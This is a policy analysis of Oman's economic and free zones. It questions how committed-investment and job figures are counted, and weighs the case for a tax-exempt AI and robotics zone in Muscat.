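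Figures for committed investment in Oman's industrial cities may include cancelled projects. Madayn, the state body that runs the cities, signed 239 agreements worth RO251 million in 2025 and cancelled 180 leases. Its committed investment grew by 3.32%, to RO7.81 billion, which matches the value of the new agreements with nothing subtracted for the cancelled leases. Those leases could have been for tiny plots, but it would be surprising if they had no value.

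Early promises at Duqm also proved far too high. In 2016, a Chinese company agreed to develop an industrial park there, with up to $10 billion of investment expected by 2022, according to AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese development finance. *Deals signed for $3 billion Chinese projects in Duqm SEZ* reports that investors signed deals for the first $3 billion the next year. Yet in December 2021, committed investment in all of Duqm was only RO3.6 billion (about $9.4 billion), according to the Oman Observer's *2026–2030 plan to boost Oman’s economic zones*, so the park almost certainly fell well short of its target.

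A few large projects can dominate investment figures. Commitments in the Sohar Free Zone more than doubled in 2024, from RO600 million to over RO1.3 billion, mainly because of one factory that makes material for solar panels (Al Sunaidy, *Speech of His Excellency*, 2025). In June 2026, OPAZ signed ten documents for Duqm worth RO2.9 billion (Oman's Foreign Ministry, *10 agreements signed for new projects in Duqm*, 2026). More than half of that amount was for another part of ACME's existing project, and some of the documents were only memoranda of cooperation.

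Officials sometimes exaggerate the growth as well. In OPAZ's *Economic, Free Zones in Oman Cement Their Status as Premier Investment Destinations* (2025), its deputy chairman, Ahmed Al Dheeb, said investment had "doubled" in five years, but the figures he gave show a 56% increase, from RO14.12 billion to RO22 billion.

Almost none of this experience is with technology companies. About 97% of the investment added in 2025 was industrial. Commerce, services, logistics and technology together received the rest, roughly RO43 million. Afouq hopes to attract more than twice that amount to the Muscat zone alone, though over several years.

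### What have the zones produced?

The best evidence of results is a survey that OPAZ carried out with Oman's statistics centre in 2024. It found that businesses in the zones and industrial cities produced 7.5% of GDP in 2022 and exported goods worth more than RO4.5 billion, or 38% of non-oil exports, according to OPAZ (2025). The survey doesn't show how many of these businesses would have opened in Oman without a zone.

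The zones had 84,979 workers at the end of 2025, including 30,780 Omanis (36%), according to the Oman Observer's *OPAZ cites RO 22.4bn cumulative investment*. That is one worker for every RO264,000 of committed investment. At the same ratio, Afouq's plan would produce only about 400 jobs. It should produce more, because an office worker needs much cheaper equipment than a refinery worker.

OPAZ says that the zones provided 4,467 jobs for Omanis in 2025, well above its target of 2,500. But the number of Omanis working there, which had already passed 29,000 a year earlier, grew by less than 1,800. The 4,467 figure probably counts all hires, including replacements for workers who had left. The total workforce grew by about 7,000 that year, so roughly three-quarters of the net new jobs went to foreigners.

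Omani employment at Duqm is growing from a low base. The zone had 12,400 workers in June 2025, 3,245 of them Omani, according to the Oman Observer's *Duqm 2025-30 strategy focuses on sub-zones, priority sectors* (2025). The Omani share rose from 20% to 26% in a year, and the number of Omanis more than doubled. Several large plants are still under construction, so some of these jobs may be temporary.

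### How full are the zones?

OPAZ does not appear to publish an occupancy rate for Duqm or for the zones as a whole. Al Sunaidy said in 2025 that Raysut Industrial City, near Salalah, had "high occupancy rates", but gave no number. The government has more than doubled Raysut's area, to over nine square kilometres, which suggests real demand there.

Demand looks weaker in the industrial cities of Ibri, Sur and Mahas. Al Sunaidy also announced that new projects there will pay lower rents for several years, which wouldn't normally be necessary if companies were already waiting for space.

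Building permits may be a better guide to investment than contracts, because an investor who applies for a permit has usually paid for a design. OPAZ's one-stop shop issued 284 building permits in 2025. OPAZ also tracks 294 projects from negotiation to the start of construction. If it published how many had reached each stage, outsiders could see how much of the committed investment leads to construction.

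### The case for zones

A zone can still be useful if most of its tenants would have come to Oman anyway, as long as it helps them grow. For example, faster permits let a company open and start hiring sooner. OPAZ's one-stop shop issued 2,509 business licences and 7,114 work permits in 2025. In the satellite study, zones with a one-stop shop grew no faster than the rest, but Frick and colleagues warn that their data could not distinguish an office that works well from one that exists only on paper.

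Shared facilities could matter more to a start-up. If a robotics laboratory cost RO1 million, few young companies could afford to build one, but 20 of them could share it for RO50,000 each. UNCTAD notes that companies in related industries have more scope to share equipment and services than companies with nothing in common. This supports reserving the zone for AI and robotics, which the decree does not do. Sharing a laboratory does not require the tax exemption, because Afouq could rent it out to companies that pay tax.

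Ghana turned around a struggling zone at Tema. The country's free zones exported goods worth only $105 million in 2005. The authorities then grouped companies at Tema by industry, set aside space for a technology incubator, and opened a section where local companies could rent space without getting the foreign exporters' tax breaks. In the year to June 2009, companies in the free zone exported $281 million. The rise may have had other causes, but a section for local companies is a good idea for Muscat, because the government would lose no tax when an Omani company moved there. OPAZ may be able to open a similar section under Article 20 of the Zones Law.

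The best argument for the tax exemption is that it could bring investment that Oman would otherwise lose to its neighbours. A founder choosing between Dubai and Muscat can already get a low tax rate in Dubai, and might not choose Muscat if Oman charged 15%. In UNCTAD's survey, the most common challenge for zones was competition with neighbouring countries, which 47% of agencies named. But only 25% complained that their incentives were too small, while 43% mentioned poor infrastructure and 42% a lack of capable local suppliers or links with them. Matching Dubai's taxes might lead founders to consider Muscat, but they would still need engineers and customers.

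OPAZ could find out with fairly little effort how much of the zone's investment would not have come anyway. For the register it already has to keep, it could ask each applicant where its staff worked a year earlier and which other cities it had considered, then publish the number of companies that had moved from elsewhere in Oman. Some applicants would exaggerate their interest in Dubai, but OPAZ could easily check whether they previously had an address in Muscat.
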